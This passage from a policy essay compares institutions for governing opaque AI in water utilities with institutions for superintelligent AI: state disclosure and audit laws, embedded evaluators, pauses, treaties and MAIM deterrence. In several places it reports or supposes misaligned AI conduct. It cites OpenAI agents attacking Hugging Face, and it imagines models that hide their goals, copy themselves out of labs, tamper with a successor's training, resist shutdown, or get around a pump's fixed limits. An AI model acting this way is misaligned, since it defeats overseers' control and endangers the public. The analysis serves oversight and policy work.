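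DORA also lets European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. The regulators used the banks' registers to identify these suppliers, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No water regulator has a comparable list.

DORA deals with dependence on suppliers, which matters as much as opacity when many operators use the same model. It does not solve opacity, since a bank can comply with every rule and still be unable to explain what a model did.

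### Two recent sets of recommendations

In a report for the Carnegie Endowment published on December 3, 2026, Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to use established methods for making new technology resilient when they deploy AI in critical infrastructure. They want this done now, before AI is so deeply embedded that removing it or correcting its faults becomes prohibitively expensive. As a warning, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The report's recommendations are addressed to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies.

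The OT Cyber Coalition, a group of companies that sell security for industrial equipment, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on November 17. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The recommendations cover stronger basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for operational technology, and resilience during disruptions.

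Both groups want infrastructure that keeps working when something fails. The coalition mainly worries about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and reach industrial controllers, while Pendleton and colleagues also worry that AI installed by the operators themselves could fail without an attack. The coalition's security measures could stop a criminal from tampering with the pump scheduler but would do little if the scheduler misread a heatwave. The coalition's resilience proposals might help in both cases.

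They also differ on how much more AI to install. The coalition wants more of it in defences. That would increase sales for some of its members, but attackers' growing use of AI is also a good reason. Pendleton and colleagues think AI is already being adopted faster than safeguards are. A utility could reasonably follow both by using AI to look for intruders without letting it operate pumps.

### Many utilities, few suppliers

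A regulator that audits one utility at a time can approve a hundred careful operators who all depend on the same model. Counting vendors may not reveal this, because different vendors can adapt the same underlying model. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. If four vendors each supply a quarter of the utilities, vendor concentration is 2,500, regardless of which models they use. Model concentration is 3,750 if two of the vendors share a model and the other two each use a different one, and 10,000 if all four share one.

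Water regulators therefore need a register like the banks', but it should list the underlying model and its version as well as the vendor. They could also require suppliers to send each update to a few utilities first and wait before sending it to the rest. That would limit the damage from faults that appear within days, but not from faults that appear only during a drought.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and argues that the United States should treat AI companies themselves as critical infrastructure (ARI, 2026). It wants CISA to lead on the sector's cybersecurity, although SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. The designation would unlock federal resources to protect data centres and models from attack, but it would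 not stop many utilities from choosing the same model.

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether the utilities they cover share the same AI model. If an insurer covers 100 utilities, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than five claims in a year is about 0.05%. If one shared fault causes them all, the expected cost is the same, but there is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion at once. This may be one reason insurers are wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that their withdrawal from covering AI is a loss, because insurers can reward good practice with lower premiums, which helps make it an industry standard.

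Governments could use insurers to estimate the shared exposure. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the US Treasury requires all but the smallest insurers of terrorism risk to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. The 2026 exercise includes a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia. In a similar exercise, insurers could estimate what they would owe if a widely used model failed at every utility in the same week.

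### Utilities without experts

Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve 3,300 people or fewer, and some have only a handful of employees. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, found that differences in resources strongly affect which operators can manage AI's risks. It recommends programmes that give poorer operators money, data, staff and advice. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also recommends that Congress fund local utilities.

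Without such help, a small utility may adopt the required rules but be unable to follow them. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* calls this the "institutional mirage of AI governance", in which rules depend on staff and systems that are among the first to fail under stress. For example, a utility's written policy may require an engineer to review the model's schedule every day, but in a storm its only engineer may be out repairing a pipe.

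A state agency could test models on behalf of all its small utilities and publish a list of approved ones. This would save a lot of work, but it would also push the utilities towards the same product, so the agency should try to approve at least two products with different underlying models. Many small utilities might do better to keep their timers than to adopt AI.

### Failures that cross sectors

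The water utility needs electricity for its pumps, and its model may run in a distant data centre that needs electricity too. A long power cut could therefore stop both the pumps and the model that schedules them. If the data centre uses water for cooling, the resulting water shortage could then slow its recovery. The power and water regulators would each see the failure in their own sector, but neither would be responsible for the connection between the two.

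DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024) found that US federal agencies did not fully understand critical operational technology or how failures might cascade through it. The president's science advisers, PCAST, had proposed a national observatory to study weaknesses across infrastructure, and minimum levels of service that each sector should be able to deliver. For the water utility, the minimum might be 50 litres per person per day with no power from the grid and no connection to the data centre. Such a target is useful because the utility has to meet it whichever sector fails first.

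The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces that on December 9 the institute will present recommendations on AI-related cyber disruptions to services that people's lives depend on.

### Whether strict rules would do more harm than good

AI could prevent outages as well as cause them, so rules that delay its adoption can also do harm. Suppose that AI would prevent one outage a year at each of 100 water utilities, and that each outage would leave 10,000 people without water for a day. AI would then prevent 1 million person-days without water a year, and a rule that delayed adoption by six months for testing would result in 500,000 person-days without water.

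Suppose also that all the utilities use the same model, and it has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that cuts off all 10 million people for three days. If the testing halves that chance, it prevents 150,000 person-days of outage a year on average, and the rule makes up for the delay after about three years and four months. A utility that expects to keep the model for 15 years should then accept the rule. But if testing removed only a tenth of the risk, the rule would take almost 17 years to make up for the delay. The case for strict rules therefore depends on whether the tests find real faults.

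The harm from delay also depends on what the AI does. A utility that waits six months for a pump scheduler loses some money, but one that waits that long to repair a known security flaw could be hacked in the meantime. Regulators could approve advisory tools with few checks and reserve demanding tests for models that control equipment. When a supplier updates a model, the utility can usually keep running the old version while engineers test the new one.

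Rules can also speed up adoption, since utilities hold back from AI partly because they cannot audit it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing in AI. Factors other than regulation also delay adoption. The companies that warned in August of AI-enabled attacks also asked for wider access to defensive AI for infrastructure operators. Experts quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) think the challenge is turning those tools into practical readiness, which takes trained staff and sound basic security.

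The objection is stronger against a future system of heavy licensing than against the present rules. The American guidance that applies to the pump scheduler is voluntary, and the EU's duties would probably not cover the scheduler even in 2028.

### What an auditor should ask for

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains why an organisational chart, which many organisations offer when asked about oversight, is not enough. An auditor needs the name of the person who reviews the AI's output, what authority that person has, what would make them intervene, and whom they would call. The auditor also needs a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the pump scheduler, each decision should have a person responsible for it and leave evidence.

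| Decision | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI | Board | A comparison with the timer that includes the cost of tests and drills |
| What it may control | Chief engineer | The fixed limits, the calculation behind them, and proof that the model cannot change them |
| Which rare conditions to test | Chief engineer | The list of conditions, the tests the model failed, and what changed afterwards |
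| Manual fallback | Operations manager | The date, shift and takeover time of every drill |
| Logging | Operations manager | Inputs, outputs, model version and overrides for a day that the auditor picks |
| Choice of supplier | Board | The underlying model, the exit plan, and the supplier's duty to report faults |
| Incident reporting | Compliance manager | Reports of near misses as well as failures, and who received them |
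| Restart | Chief engineer, or the regulator if customers lost water | A signed decision that gives the cause, or explains why the limits would contain a repeat |

Documents can be out of date, so the auditor should also run tests in person. One good test is to arrive during a night shift, ask the staff to switch the model off, and time how long they take to get the pumps running by hand. If they take longer than the tanks' reserve would last, the utility should increase the reserve before it switches the model back on.

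## Institutions for superintelligent AI

Safety rules usually follow accidents. Investigators find out why a plane crashed, and a new rule stops other planes from crashing for the same reason. It can take more than one disaster to produce a rule, even when people recover from each. After a freeze caused rolling blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended that power stations prepare for cold weather, but the state made this compulsory only after the much deadlier freeze of 2021.

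The cycle works only if people are still in charge after the accident, which they would not be if an AI system had permanently escaped human control. Institutions for superintelligent AI therefore have to act on weaker evidence, such as a worrying test or a near miss, and some of their alarms will be false.

Near misses can prompt action. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But a system that hid its goals well might give no such warning.

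### Few developers and scarce chips

A water regulator may have thousands of utilities to watch, but only a few companies can build the most capable AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies that signed a safety pledge at the White House on September 29: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. (The accord's name is misleading. President Trump ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so it covers existing models.)

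The hardware comes from even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments can restrict exports at any of these points. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes.

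California and New York both define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips reach that number in about 29 days.

Such a threshold is useful only if dangerous models need that much computing, and many may not. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models") reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. With 14 megawatts, 10,000 chips could do a tenth of the threshold's computing in the same 29 days. Some of the world's best models may therefore fall outside the legal definition, and a secret project would be easier to hide than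 the threshold suggests. Legislators could add a second test based on what a model can do, but they would need someone to run it.

### Disclosure and incident reports

The weakest legal instrument requires developers to tell the public and the government what they are doing, as California's SB 53 has since January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, quotes the legislature's concern about "loss of control", so the law addresses the superintelligence threat as well as misuse.

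Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, according to another firm, Sidley. This covers an important gap, because a company's best model may be unreleased. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, and that the November one was significantly more capable than the best model on sale.

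SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to Fisher Phillips, the earlier bill's requirements included a way to shut models down, extensive testing before release and incident reports within 72 hours. It would also have made developers strictly liable for some harms.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It restores the 72-hour deadline and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. An incident report has to give only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can also file reports, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

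The states' attorneys general enforce these laws, mainly through fines, and private citizens can't sue under them. Neither law gives an official a general power to stop a training run. A regulator who learned that a model had copied itself out of a laboratory would have to rely on the company or on other laws to respond. Disclosure also depends on the developer noticing the incident, which is hardest when a model is deceptive.

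### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an annual independent audit. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an auditor and provide all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish (Wilson Sonsini). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

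The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A developer that promised little could therefore pass easily, while one that promised more might fail. Publishing the frameworks discourages very weak promises, but the audit itself does not make a company promise enough.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that small matters less than the publicity, and neither would matter after a permanent loss of control.

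New York dropped a similar audit requirement after industry lobbying. Illinois kept its requirement but delayed it, which will give people time to develop the expertise that audits need, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Annual audits are also slow, so if models improve greatly every few months, the auditor may report on a model that the company has already replaced.

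### Evaluators inside the companies

A team working inside a company can examine a model during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier. Long before any customer used it, a misaligned model might also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

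Anthropic moved first in October, when it gave six employees of METR, the evaluation non-profit, company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. It required heavy redactions in November, although METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company limits publication because some of the information could help malicious people or competitors.

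OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Their tasks differ widely:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards.
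- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though they may report a refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

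Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

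The more serious objection is that METR lacks authority. Its published work on Anthropic has been critical enough to suggest that friendship has not silenced it, but even a fully independent METR could not stop a training run. A law could guarantee evaluators access and require them to report a serious danger directly to an official who could order a halt. The White House accord currently comes closest to this, since it calls for outside evaluators who report to an independent committee of each company's board, but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

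### Limits and pauses

Stronger proposals would restrict development itself. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. The institute's 2025 statement proposes a prohibition with no set end date. Scientific agreement on safety is a condition for lifting it, but the statement does not say who would declare that scientists agree.

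The companies now discuss slowing down. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the improvement of models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he proposed a legal waiting period before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days as an experiment. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

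In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If a dangerous system is six generations away, as Häggström optimistically supposes, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and the proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540. Both figures are upper limits, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

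The wait is more useful as time for testing than as a delay, but 14 days still looks short for that, given that the pilots at OpenAI last between six weeks and four months. The rule would also be hard to enforce. It bars the new model from research meant to improve future models, but it is not obvious whether that covers an engineer using it to repair software that the researchers depend on.

A limit could instead depend on ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that each laboratory adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text in the first stage of training:

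loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, e^loss, which is easier to picture. A model that always gives the correct next word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. (Models actually predict pieces of words.) Lower perplexity means better prediction and usually a more capable model.

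In response, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could know in advance that it was approaching a limit. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more dangerous.

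Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers other possible triggers: how much of the AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A rule might require a company to wait when AI's share of the research passes a set level and oversight has not kept up. Companies could manipulate any of these numbers, so outsiders would have to verify them.

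### International agreement

Limiting development in one country can push it into another, and a misaligned system could spread from wherever it was built. The international proposals of November 2026 acknowledge this but have little force so far.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

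Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would commit countries to keeping humans in control of AI, disclosing risks and incidents, and allowing independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris Call if either is willing to negotiate.

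A binding treaty would also need inspections. Inspectors could count chips while only a few companies make them, but they would also have to know what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running a model for customers. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors examine computing records that also contain commercial and military secrets. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are working on a small version of this problem, and even at that scale companies and evaluators disagree about how much outsiders may see.

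### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries can't agree, they might restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence first.

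The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the other side could still retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the great powers' position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities. They also propose tracking advanced chips to keep them from terrorists and hostile states.

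Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to act on uncertain evidence before the event it fears. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether states could observe rivals' progress well enough. McCandlish's disclosure makes that problem worse, since the size of a data centre may be a poor guide to the ability of the model inside it. States also have little time to act. If a government needs three months to detect a project and decide what to do, it can stop one that takes a year but not one that AI has shortened to ten weeks.

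Sabotage might also only delay a project. The developers can restore a model from a copy, and after the first attack they would probably hide or fortify the next data centre. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war worse than most infrastructure failures. The threat of sabotage might still be useful if it brought governments to negotiate, but it would be reckless to rely on it without a treaty or some other way to calm a crisis.

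### Objections and replies

Some critics think such institutions would protect the companies they regulate from smaller competitors. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The American laws partly address this by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. A pause is harder to defend against this criticism, because it could keep the leading companies ahead. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced its waiting period. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the wait to hurt the company much.

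Another objection is that the rules address a danger that may not exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would prioritize resilience instead. This objection is a good reason to require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. Incident reports impose little burden and would help show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. An indefinite prohibition would delay medicines and other benefits, so it needs a much stronger case. But waiting for conclusive proof of danger would repeat the mistake of relying on accidents.

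Institutions strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also abuse their power. An agency that licensed every large training run could punish the government's opponents, and a single approved laboratory would be a tempting target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile. Governments could divide the powers so that evaluators publish their findings, a regulator may order only a short halt, and a court must approve a longer one. This would reduce the risk of abuse but slow the response.

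National rules also can't bind a rival state. Suppose a country has a six-month lead, develops two new models a year, and requires a 90-day wait after each. If every wait delayed progress by its full length, the lead would disappear in about a year. That limits how much a country can do alone, though a short pause could still be worthwhile. The rival's leaders don't want to lose control of their own AI either, so an agreement would require less trust than one in which cheating clearly benefits the cheater. Each side would still worry that the other underestimates the danger.

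### How the needs differ

| | Opaque infrastructure AI | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Thousands of utilities, hospitals and banks, and their suppliers | A few frontier developers, and the companies that make and operate advanced chips |
| When action must come | Before installation, and again after each failure | Before a system can resist correction, which may be before its release |
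| What evidence triggers it | Failed drills, near misses, outages and tests in rare conditions | Dangerous test results, near misses inside the developer, and signs that AI is rapidly speeding up AI research |
| How far it must reach across borders | Mostly within one country, except for shared suppliers and connected grids | Every country able to build such a system |

Incident reporting could help with both threats. Suppose an AI agent at a water utility finds a way around the fixed limits on the pumps, and an employee stops it before any customer loses water. The water regulator may see a minor near miss, but the developer and anyone watching for loss of control would see an important warning. A single reporting form could record the underlying model, its version and whether the agent exceeded its permissions, and the agency that received it could alert both the water regulator and the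 AI regulator. From January, New York's system will accept reports from the public, so the utility's engineer could try reporting there. Getting information from AI regulators to water regulators may be harder. Some of the reports California receives are exempt from its public records law, so a water regulator elsewhere might never learn that a model used by its utilities had misbehaved in a laboratory.

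Both kinds of regulator also need people who can test models and look for hidden faults. Few people can do this well, and METR alone is already working inside two companies. Public funding to train more evaluators would help both state agencies that test models for small utilities and the auditors Illinois will need in 2028.

Other institutions address only one of the two threats. Manual control can keep water flowing after a pump model fails, but there is no equivalent for a superintelligent system that resists shutdown. Insurers can pay for a burst main but could not cover a permanent loss of human control. A waiting period for new frontier models would not make an old scheduling model safer in a heatwave. Utilities can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it at a few sites first, but this works only if the danger begins when the model reaches customers. The danger from a superintelligent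 system could begin earlier, on the developer's own computers.
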